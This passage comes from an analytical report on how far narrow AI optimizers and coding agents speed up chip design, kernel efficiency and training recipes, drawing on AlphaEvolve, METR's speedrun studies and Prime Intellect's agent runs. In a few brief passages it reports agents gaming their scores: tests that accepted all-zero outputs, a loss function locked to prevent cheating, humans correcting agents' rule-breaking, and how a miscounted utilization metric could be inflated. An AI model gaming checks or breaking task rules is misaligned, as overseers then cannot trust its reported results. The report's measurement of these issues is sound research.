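| Synopsys tool, Samsung | 12% faster, 25% less power, 5% less area | None reported |
| Cadence tool, MediaTek | 5% less area, 6% less power | Over 50% higher productivity |
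| Design tool, Renesas | None reported | 10 days for one engineer instead of months for several |
| OpenAI's models, Jalapeño | 8–10% less area in two types of unit | About a month |

Saving a lot of time on one task can shorten the whole schedule only slightly. OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* compares this with 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out, which is considered fast for such a chip. But the two periods start at different points. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says the nine months began with the first circuit code, and Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from when the first team members were hired.

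Sixteen months is still quick, but AI may not be the main reason. Broadcom, an experienced chip company, turned the design into a manufacturable chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) reports that Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months. That was years before AlphaChip, though the first TPU was a much simpler chip.

Verification, or checking that the design does what it should, could be a better target for saving time. It often takes more than half the schedule, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*. Futurum Group reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told an industry event that engineers launch hundreds of AI agents for verification, timing and area work. Ho also said this is much less straightforward than writing and testing ordinary code. OpenAI has not published how much time the agents saved.

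### From design to installed chips

After tape-out, the factory must make the first chips, engineers must test them and often revise the design, and production must build up before the chips can supply a working data centre. OpenAI began work on Jalapeño in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in November 2025. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027. That is about three and a half years in total, with about two of them after tape-out, when little work remains for a layout or circuit optimizer.

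Saving a month of design time therefore brings the chip forward by a month at most. With price-performance growing 1.49× a year, a month's improvement is about 3.4%. This gain is one-off, because if every later generation also arrives a month early, the gap stays at one month and the growth rate doesn't change. Growth speeds up only if the generations come closer together. If design were the only limit on a two-year cycle, shortening each cycle by a month would speed up progress by about 4%. Companies with several chips in development at once may gain less, since a new generation doesn't have to wait for the previous one.

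Jalapeño also adds little training compute directly. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip isn't meant for training new models, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers. The chip could free other chips for training, or generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but nobody has measured either effect.

### Spending has no score to search against

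Spending on training grows by 3.5× a year because companies raise money, order chips, secure electricity and build data centres. A program can calculate the cost of a building plan, but it can't try a thousand versions of a loan agreement and keep the one a bank accepts. The results depend on other people's decisions and arrive too slowly for a search.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so companies must commit to much of the capacity for 2028 by the end of 2026. Power may be a tighter limit than money. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI currently lacks data-centre power more than budget or floor space. Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building it, and some operators install gas turbines to avoid the wait.

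Chip supply also depends on negotiation. In the 2025 podcast, Brockman said that Broadcom's Charlie Kawwas seemed to be in a different part of the world on every call, trying to secure capacity.

Optimizers can help with technical problems. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved a neural network for planning power flows in an electricity grid, raising the share of problems for which it found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Better planning software might let a grid operator study new connections faster, but people still have to approve and build them.

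If electricity limits how much computation a site can do, a more efficient chip lets it do more. The second version of Jalapeño gives about 25% more performance per watt than the first. That gain counts as hardware progress, so it doesn't add to the tools' reach in compute spending.

### The indirect route through revenue

A narrow optimizer could still raise spending indirectly. Suppose it finds a faster way to run a model. The developer can then lower the price or offer a better service, more people use the model, revenue rises, and the developer buys more chips. OpenAI described this cycle when it announced Jalapeño, saying that better products bring more revenue, which lets the company "reinvest in the next generation of infrastructure". Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in the 2025 podcast that making things ten times more efficient leads to 20 times the demand.

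The mechanism is plausible and could matter a lot over several years, but each step can fail. The developer may keep the saving as profit, competitors may match the lower price, and extra computing power may go to customers instead of training. Even if the money reaches the training budget, power and construction can delay its use by years. Altman's remark is also about efficiency gains in general and doesn't measure the effect of narrow optimizers.

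Attribution is also a problem. Bigger training runs, better data, new methods and good product design all improve products and so bring in revenue. If the optimizer gets credit for the spending that its improvements lead to, every other source of improvement should get credit for the spending it leads to. Spending would then no longer be a separate source of progress, and the log shares would have to change.

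Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on serving customers and $2 billion on training. If an optimizer cuts serving costs by 1% and the whole $100 million goes into training, the training budget rises by 5%. On a log scale, that is about 4% of one year's growth at 3.5×. To contribute as much the next year, the tool would need to find a new saving large enough to add 5% to a training budget that is now 3.5 times as large. Evidence for a higher figure would have to show that spending would not have risen without such savings.

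### Low and high estimates

For hardware, a reach of **5% to 30%** seems reasonable. The low figure counts only circuits and layout. If the units that OpenAI shrank by 8–10% take up about half of a chip, the chip gets roughly 5% smaller, in line with the Samsung and MediaTek figures. If a new generation arrives every two years, a 5% saving is about 6% of the growth in price-performance over those two years. Rounding down to 5% is sensible because some of the savings may only repeat what people would have found a little later, and because an optimizer that stays 5% ahead of human designers in every generation doesn't add to growth after the first one.

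The high figure adds half of the number-format gains, or about 20% of the total, and another 5% for tuning architectures in simulation. Both additions are guesses about how much of that work someone could specify in advance. Dally's breakdown covers peak inference speed, so it is only a rough guide to price-performance, which also depends on manufacturing costs and profit margins. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom taking a smaller margin than Nvidia, which no circuit search could have produced. A reach well above 30% would require optimizers to invent new formats and architectures, but the evidence so far mostly concerns improvements to designs that people had already chosen.

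For spending, the range is **0% to 5%**. Zero is the better default, since no published evidence traces growth in training budgets to a narrow optimizer. The 5% allows for savings like those in the example, repeated every year and spent entirely on training. At 5%, spending would have grown by about 3.3× a year without the tools, instead of 3.5×.

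## Judging the reach in low-level efficiency

Speed is one of the easiest things in AI research to score, because a program can time two versions of the same computation and check that their answers match. Low-level efficiency therefore suits narrow optimizers better than chip design or spending does, and large companies already use the results of automated search every day. But each improvement affects only part of a training run, and no chip can run faster than its peak speed.

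### What engineers optimize

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and AI chips have special circuits for it. These circuits sit idle when their data arrives late, so much of the low-level work aims to keep them busy.

A kernel usually cuts a large matrix into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. If a matrix has 1,100 rows and each tile has 256, the kernel needs five tiles, which cover 1,280 rows. It fills the 180 extra rows with zeros and processes them too, which is 16% more work than necessary. Tiles of 128 rows would add about 5%, but smaller tiles reuse each piece of data less, so the chip has to fetch more from memory. The best size depends on the chip and on the shape of the matrix.

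Moving data to and from memory can take longer than doing the arithmetic. Attention is the step where a Transformer compares each token with the others. For a text of 32,768 tokens, it produces a table of about a billion scores, and a model computes many such tables. FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, works through the table tile by tile and keeps running totals, so it never has to store the whole table.

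Engineers can also use numbers with fewer bits, which chips move and multiply faster. According to Nvidia, training with its 4-bit format got more performance out of the same Blackwell chips. Rounding can damage the model, so evaluating this kind of change requires checking the loss in a training run as well as measuring speed.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across many, and the chips spend time exchanging results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this overhead at roughly 10–15% on 64 chips for one common method. Another method gives each chip a few layers of the model, which run in sequence. With four such stages, the chips are idle 15–25% of the time. A program can time different ways of splitting the model and keep the fastest.

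Finally, a scheduler decides which machines run which jobs. According to the same guide, scattering a job at random over a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower, because the data has to cross a congested network.

### AlphaEvolve's results at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known training result concerns the tile sizes in a kernel used to train Gemini. Google's engineers could search for the best tiles each time the shape of a matrix changed, which interrupted their work, or write a general rule by hand, which took months. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the rule. They collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half for a final test. Each candidate rule ran on real TPUs and was scored by running time. Tile sizes affect the kernel's speed but not the mathematics, so a bad rule couldn't make its results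 wrong. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve also edited a version of FlashAttention that a compiler had already optimized, and sped it up by as much as 32.5%. The code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Human experts confirmed that the edited code was correct for every input. The kernel belonged to a model already serving users, so the gain saved inference compute and did not shorten any training run.

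The third result came from Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its free processors are useless to new jobs, and the reverse is also true. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The scheduler prefers machines with higher scores. If a job would take 20% of the processors and 20% of the memory, the machine scores −2.4. If it would take 10% of the processors and 60% of the memory, the machine scores about −6.9, because the job would leave a lot of processor capacity but little memory to use with it. The search tested rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then checked the winning rule on newer workloads before using it across the company, where it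 recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average. The rule balances processors against memory for all kinds of jobs, so it is unclear how much of the 0.7% goes to AI training.

Google has since reported larger gains outside its own models. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. Google did not describe Klarna's original code, but a gain that large suggests nobody had tuned it much.

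Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the original results in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). He called the efficiency gains impressive but found too little detail to evaluate them. He also asked Google to publish how much human time and computing the successful and failed attempts had taken. Without those figures, nobody outside Google can work out how much of either went into the 1% gain.

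### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

The drop from 23% to 1% follows from a simple formula. If a kernel takes up a share s of the training time and becomes σ times as fast, the run gets shorter by

s × (1 − 1/σ)

With σ = 1.23, the part in brackets is 0.187. The whole run became 1% shorter, so s = 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have shortened the run by only about 5%.

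The 1% can also be expressed as calendar time. A developer who needs 1% less time gets about 1.01 times as much training from the same chips. If software progress is 3× a year, it delivers the same gain in ln(1.01) / ln(3) = 0.009 years, or about three days. At 10× a year, it takes about a day and a half. The 0.7% from scheduling would equal just over two days of progress at the 3× rate, even if all of it went to training.

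Each of these gains can be made only once, so a developer would need about 109 separate savings of 1% to match one year of progress at 3×. If engineers would have found an equally good rule a few months later, AlphaEvolve's contribution lasted only those months.

### Generated kernels against expert code

Reported speedups for many kernel-writing systems are far above 23%, mainly because the baseline is weaker. The baseline is often PyTorch, the standard software for building models, whose general-purpose code may be slow for a particular task. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), for example, coding agents produced kernels for Nvidia's B200 without hand-written chip code, but the reported speedups are relative to PyTorch. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels for the company's recommendation models, some of which run up to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch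 versions.

*AdaExplore* (2026) shows how much a reported speedup depends on the baseline. On grouped-query attention, a memory-saving variant of attention, its best kernel was 18 times as fast as PyTorch but 6.5 times slower than the expert code in FlashInfer, a library of tuned kernels. On matrix multiplication, it reached only 42% of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library. It was faster than expert code on RMSNorm, a simple rescaling step in which most of the time goes to memory access.

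The toughest comparison is with attention kernels that engineers had already spent months tuning. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia gave a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 a B200 chip, the chip's documentation and the source code of FlashAttention-4, the latest version of FlashAttention. The agent worked for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions of its kernel. The final version was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than the kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library. In some tests with shorter texts, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

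The same system did much better on GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention that fewer people had tuned. AlphaEvolve had similar success with encryption software. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used 100 TPUs for up to 24 hours and made three operations 1.18 to 2.5 times as fast as the best human-engineered versions. The largest single improvement came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which nearly halved the running time at that stage.

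| System | Task | Baseline | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KernelEvolve* | Recommendation models | PyTorch | Up to 17× |
| Chen and colleagues | GatedDeltaNet | Open-source library | Up to 4.1× |
| Gorantala and colleagues | Encryption | Best human-engineered code | 1.18× to 2.5× |
| *AdaExplore* | RMSNorm | FlashInfer | 1.75× |
| Novikov and colleagues | Tiling for Gemini | Experts' rule | 1.23× |
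| Chen and colleagues | Attention | cuDNN | Up to 1.035× |
| *AdaExplore* | Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | 0.42× |

Some gains remain when the comparison is with expert code, but they tend to shrink as the baseline gets better. The most heavily used kernels, where a speedup would matter most, have usually been tuned the most, so they have the least room for improvement.

The gain in attention would also be hard to notice in many training runs. Chen and colleagues tuned only the forward pass, which produces a model's predictions. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run in which the core of attention made up only about 2% of the arithmetic. If that core took 4% of the training time, making it 3.5% faster in both passes would save a little over 0.1% of the training time. Training on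 long texts would benefit more.

### How much of a training run new kernels can affect

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured where the time goes in complete models. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter language model, 64% of the time went to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that they considered already optimal. Another 18% went to updating the parameters. That step moves 88 gigabytes through memory, which should take 59 milliseconds at a realistic speed, and the existing code already took only 56. That left 16% of the time for new kernels to improve.

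They then tested how often a model could write better kernels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat the fastest of three standard versions on 22 of 56 problems, with a median speedup of 1.235×. They counted only kernels that passed extra checks, since the benchmark's own test accepted an output of all zeros on some problems. The formula gives the saving for the whole training run:

0.16 × (22/56) × (1 − 1/1.235) = 1.2%

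This equals about four days of progress at a rate of 3× a year. Agarwal and colleagues' table gives 2.4%, but that figure matches the higher success rate and speedup they measured on kernels for recommendation systems. Either way, the result is close to the 1% that Google got from one kernel.

Larger models may leave even less for new kernels to improve. When the researchers ran a finished model with 70 billion parameters, new kernels could affect only 8.9% of the running time, compared with 16.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Operations on bigger matrices take up more of the work in the larger model, and existing libraries handle them well.

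The 1.2% could still be too low, because code labeled "already optimal" may still have room to improve. AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup in a matrix multiplication kernel that experts had already tuned. If a search could make the 64% of run time in the example 3.5% faster, the run would be another 2.2% shorter. The tests also used only two A100 chips, so they could not measure the time that thousands of chips spend waiting for each other.

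### The ceiling on utilization

All these gains together are limited because utilization can't exceed 100%. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 420 billion operations per token. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If each chip in a cluster processes 942 tokens a second, it does about 396 trillion useful operations a second, and its utilization is 40%.

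Raising utilization from 40% to 100%, the maximum, would give 2.5 times as much training from the same chips. That equals ten months of software progress at 3× a year. The practical limit is lower because chips have to exchange data and wait for memory. Reaching 60% would give 1.5 times as much training, or about four and a half months of progress.

Some developers have much more room to improve. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* cites an internal memo that put xAI's utilization at around 11%, on a fleet of about 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival company said most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40%. Reaching 40% would give xAI about 3.6 times as much computation from the same chips, but it would only be catching up with other developers.

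Low utilization is common inside well-equipped companies too. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training jobs on a group of large Nvidia clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, when 35–50% would be healthy. Some reported figures were wrong, including one of the highest, 54%, for a job that the chips' own counters put at 26%. The software had miscounted the operations that the model needed. An optimizer that used the reported figure as its score could have raised it by making the counting error worse, without making training any faster.

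Better kernels can't fix every cause of low utilization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilization of 21% for steady pretraining but 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included, so avoiding those periods would have raised the average by a sixth. The Information reports that utilization at xAI is low partly because chips sit idle while researchers study results and decide what to do next.

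### New chips and models reopen the gap

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes explains why optimization work continues even though utilization has a ceiling. Chips get faster and clusters get bigger, so code that kept the old hardware busy underuses the new hardware, and engineers have to keep improving it just to hold utilization steady. Byrnes guesses that on one fixed setup, optimization might give 20× over a careless first version, and perhaps 3× over a version whose easiest problems have already been fixed through many months of work. But optimization can't deliver 10× every two years indefinitely, because utilization can't exceed 100% and numbers can't be shorter than one bit.

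Work that only restores utilization is easy to count twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the larger network is slower. Engineers who bring it back to 60% make the cluster 1.5 times as productive, but the usual estimate of compute growth already includes that 1.5×.

The case for a larger contribution is that the gap keeps reopening, so a tool that closes it faster is useful each time. *KernelEvolve* puts the time between hardware generations at 12 to 18 months, and each new generation makes existing optimizations obsolete. For example, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that a GB300 chip achieved 1,088 trillion operations a second with Nvidia's training software in November 2025 and 1,648 trillion, or 1.5 times as many, by June 2026.

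For a rough estimate of what faster tuning would be worth, suppose a developer uses each generation of chips for 18 months, and engineers spend the first seven months steadily raising the chips' speed to 1.5 times where it started. The average speed over the 18 months is then 93.5% of the final speed. If an optimizer did the same tuning in one month, the average would be 99%, giving the developer about 6% more computation from each generation.

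The developer would need the optimizer for each new generation to keep that 6%, so faster tuning remains useful. But as with chips that arrive a month early, the lead doesn't grow. With growth of 3× a year, it stays at about 19 days. The growth rate would rise only if each generation reached a higher utilization than the one before, and the ceiling on utilization limits how long that can continue.

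Whether utilization has been rising at all is disputed. A reply to Byrnes's post, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists published figures for well-known training runs:

| Year | Model or system | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | 1 | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM | About 6,000 | 46% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 16,000 | 38–43% |
| 2024 | MegaScale | About 12,000 | 55% |
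| 2025 | Llama 4 | 32,000 | 39% |

The commenter concludes that most optimization work only offsets the cost of communication in larger clusters. Epoch AI instead found a slight upward trend of 1.1× a year, based on 22 models, with a 90% interval of 1.0× to 1.2×. These findings are compatible because the data are too sparse to tell a small gain from none. Growth of 1.1× a year for six years would raise 30% to about 53%, which is within the range of the recent figures, but those figures are also consistent with no growth since 2022. Developers also choose which figures to publish, and a company is unlikely to publish one as low as 11%.

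Engineers made progress even though utilization stayed flat. Llama 4's training used 32,000 chips at a higher utilization than Megatron-LM reached on a single chip. Without years of work on communication between chips, those 32,000 would have been idle far more of the time, and growth in spending would have bought less training.

Writing kernels faster might also help in ways that utilization doesn't capture. At Meta, experts need two to eight weeks to write one kernel for one type of chip, and a single missing kernel can stop a model from running entirely on a new chip. The 4.1× gain on GatedDeltaNet suggests that a promising new architecture can also look slow only because nobody has tuned its kernels yet. An optimizer that writes good kernels in hours could let researchers compare architectures more fairly and let developers switch to cheaper chips sooner. Those gains would appear under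 software progress or price-performance, and nobody has measured them.

### High automation, small contribution

For low-level efficiency, a reach of **50% to 90%** seems reasonable. A program can score tile sizes, kernels, job placement and ways of splitting a model, and search has beaten expert work on several of these. The low figure leaves out changes that needed a new idea, such as FlashAttention, and lower-precision training, where a speed test alone can't show whether the model gets worse. The high figure assumes that agents like Nvidia's can handle most of this work too, while people write the tests and review the results.

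The contribution to total progress is much smaller. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1× a year equals 0.14 doublings, while effective compute doubles about four times a year when software progress is 3× a year. Low-level efficiency so accounts for about 3.5% of the total, and the part within reach of narrow optimizers is about **2% to 3%**. That share would be zero if utilization is flat, and could be as high as 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.2× a year.

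If optimizers doubled the speed of everything within their reach, overall AI progress would be 2% to 3% faster for a while. Utilization would grow by about 15% to 20% a year instead of 10%, and a developer starting at 40% would reach 60% in roughly two to three years.

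## Judging the reach in architecture details, optimizers and training settings

A faster kernel leaves a model's mathematics unchanged, so a timer and a correctness check are enough to score it. Changes to the architecture or training settings alter what the model learns, so scoring them requires a training run. If software improves 3× a year, such refinements account for roughly 15% to 25% of that progress.

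They include changes to the rule that updates a model's parameters, such as AdamW. Researchers call this rule the optimizer, but "update rule" avoids confusion with narrow optimizers.

The best evidence on who can improve a training recipe comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people and AI agents work on the same problem and are scored the same way.

### The speedrun and its clock

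Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model that starts out as the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The model trains on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and the clock stops when its validation loss reaches 3.28. Contestants may change almost anything else, from the architecture to the kernels. They publish the code for each record, and the next contestant starts from that code.

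METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

A shorter training time can come from a better recipe or from faster code. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training a GPT-2 on fixed hardware has become 707 times as fast since 2019. Separate analyses by Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both estimate that the number of operations needed fell by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, or 27× to 41× over seven years. So about half of the 707× speedup, on a log scale, came from performing the operations faster, which counts as low-level efficiency.

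A newer track of the contest avoids this by counting training steps instead of minutes, so a faster kernel doesn't improve the score. The model and the data are fixed, and contestants can change only the update rule, the initial parameters and settings such as the learning rate.

### Most of the speedup came from modest changes

In April 2026, a METR researcher rated each of the 77 records for depth and origin, with help from an AI coding assistant. Upgrading PyTorch counted as shallow. Raising the batch size in three phases counted as moderate because it took some expertise. A deep change needed a new idea or an unexpected use of an old one, and a breakthrough was new research that others widely adopted.

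| Type of change | Combined speedup | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow or moderate | 21× | 89% |
| Deep or breakthrough | 1.5× | 11% |

The boundary between moderate and deep changes is a matter of judgement, but even if a stricter judge reclassified enough records as deep to cut the 21× to 15×, shallow and moderate changes would still supply 79%. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, a review of another training contest, also reports that some of the strongest results came from careful tuning of existing components.

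It is tempting to conclude that a narrow optimizer could deliver 89% of this kind of progress. The origin of the ideas shows why that is too generous:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | 14% |

Record 12 made training 30% faster by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch feature for writing attention code. This was easy for the contestant, who mostly had to move existing code over to it, but engineers first had to design and build FlexAttention, and their work doesn't appear in the record. A tool that only adopts existing ideas will run out of them unless someone keeps producing more.

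That was already happening in the speedrun. The first 20 records mostly came from adopting published research, and only one was an invention. From January 2025 on, a third of the records were inventions. METR estimated in July 2026 that an imported idea takes about two hours of work for each 1% of speedup, and an invented one takes about eight times as long. Neither figure includes the time that outside researchers spent on the original idea.

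The overall 14% therefore understates how much recent progress depends on invention. From record 19 to April 2026, contestants cut the training time by 57%, a 2.3× speedup. If the entire 1.6× speedup from inventions had come in that period, it would account for 56% of the progress. The true share is lower because the 1.6× includes an early invention, the Muon update rule, so imported and adapted ideas must have supplied at least 44% of recent progress.

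Invention can also look a lot like search. For record 58, a contributor spent about three days trying roughly 30 ideas. Most failed, but a new way of pairing up parts of the attention mechanism made training 3.1% faster. A program could have run the same 30 tests, but the harder part was coming up with a list that included a good idea.

### From failed copies to new records

In 2025, AI agents had trouble implementing even known ideas. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code of one record and had to reproduce the next improvement. Some versions included hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. Leading reasoning models struggled even with detailed hints.

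A search that could test hundreds of programs did better later that year. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, built an AlphaEvolve-style evolutionary system and started it from the August 2025 record. OpenAI's o3 proposed the edits, and each program's score was its average time per step multiplied by its final loss. After about 900 programs, the training time had fallen from 175.2 seconds to 172.68, a drop of 1.4%. The main change was to store some large matrices as 16-bit numbers.

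This is close to a pure narrow optimizer, and its gain was about as large as those people were making at the time. Having the model describe an idea in words before writing any code produced better programs, although many more of them failed. The loss function had to be locked to prevent cheating, which also ruled out any genuine improvement to it.

By early 2026, the official history credited four records to AI systems working with human partners. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four records shallow or moderate, but it rated many of the human records from that period the same way. Nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much computing the four records took, or how closely people directed the work.

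### Autoresearch on nanochat

Karpathy's autoresearch applies a similar loop to nanochat, a small training project that can match GPT-2 for about $73. An agent edits the training code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose its next edit. When critics compared autoresearch to older automated methods, Karpathy replied that a language model that can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet is far more powerful (Fortune, 2026).

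Others have since used the task as a benchmark. The goal is to train a small model on one chip within a fixed time and reach the lowest validation loss, measured in bits per byte of text. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that Recursive's automated system lowered the best loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109. That is equivalent to reaching the old loss 1.3 times as fast.

The same system improved the NanoGPT speedrun much less. It cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, or just under 3%, according to SuanNi's *Recursive AI's First Results*. The likely reason is the same as for kernels. Contestants had spent two years on the speedrun, while the nanochat task was only a few months old. Recursive also picked its benchmarks for their clear metrics and low noise, which makes them favourable cases for automation.

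### Agents with access to other people's work

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger effort on the step-counting track. For two weeks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each worked through a coding agent that could read papers and other contestants' code. They made about 10,000 training runs and used roughly 14,000 hours of H200 chip time, which is what one eight-chip machine provides in about 73 days. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

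Most of the techniques came from other people. Opus built its best recipe around Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had just published. It found the variant only because the researchers restarted it, which made it fetch the latest submissions. In a separate phase where the researchers required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

The agents were also slow to connect related ideas. Two variants of Muon rescale the update, one before Muon's main calculation and one after it. GPT-5.5 tried rescaling after the calculation, then took another 74 hours to try rescaling before it. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to correct rule-breaking or to steer an agent away from a method it had fixated on.

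### Agents working without the internet

According to Prime Intellect's summary of NanoGPT-Bench, a test that the AI company Intology published in May 2026, each agent had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and no internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

Newer models did far better in August 2026, when Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models on the step-counting track, again without the internet. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap.

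| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days to best result | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 made about half of its progress on the first day and needed more than a week for the rest. Its lead over Opus 5 after the first day is too small to mean much, since two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point. The final lead is much larger, though Fable 5 also had more time.

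If every step takes about the same amount of compute, Fable 5's recipe is 1.21 times as compute-efficient as the starting recipe, compared with 1.27 times for the human record. It also needed fewer steps than the 2,930 that Opus 4.7 had reached in May with full access to other people's code.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that all the winning ingredients resembled published ones, and that the models mostly arrived at the same ideas. The better models were better at experimenting. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and went back to failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful alone but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

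A model without internet access can still use what it remembers from training. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had found after that date. OpenAI uses a version of the speedrun to test its models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on the task. Some of the 81.7% may therefore come from recall. Recall is still useful for tuning work, but it can't take a recipe beyond what people have published.

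### Comparing agents with people by cost

Most of the contest data show how far an agent got, but not what people could have done for the same money. METR's July 2026 study makes that comparison using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human labor produce the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

To find the horizon, METR first estimated the cost of human progress. It interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the estimates by 58% because those for the six known records had been too low. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

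The price has been surprisingly stable. METR compares it with a standard model of research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is efficiency, R is research effort, and β measures how much harder further progress gets as efficiency rises. Between the 3-minute and 1.5-minute records, A doubled, but the labor needed for another 1% gain in efficiency hardly changed. So 2^β was about 1, and β was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, but the speedrun shows no sign yet that the easy improvements have run out.

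METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 kept up with people until it had gained about 1.3%, then slowed. People could have achieved the same 1.5% speedup for about $3,750. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested their programs.

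Even if an agent beats people on a small budget, the gains from running it many times don't add up. METR explains why by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second agent of the same kind. People are slower but can reach higher. By this comparison, how much a narrow optimizer can contribute depends on how many easy improvements are left and how fast new ones appear.

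The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% gain cost people only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The estimate of human cost leaves out published research that contestants relied on and the time of people who never set a record. It also leaves out computing, which was a small expense. One of the two contestants told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records.

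In most of the agents' runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips and thinks the agents used the chips inefficiently. A better setup should make the same gains cheaper, but METR doesn't expect it to raise the largest gain by much.

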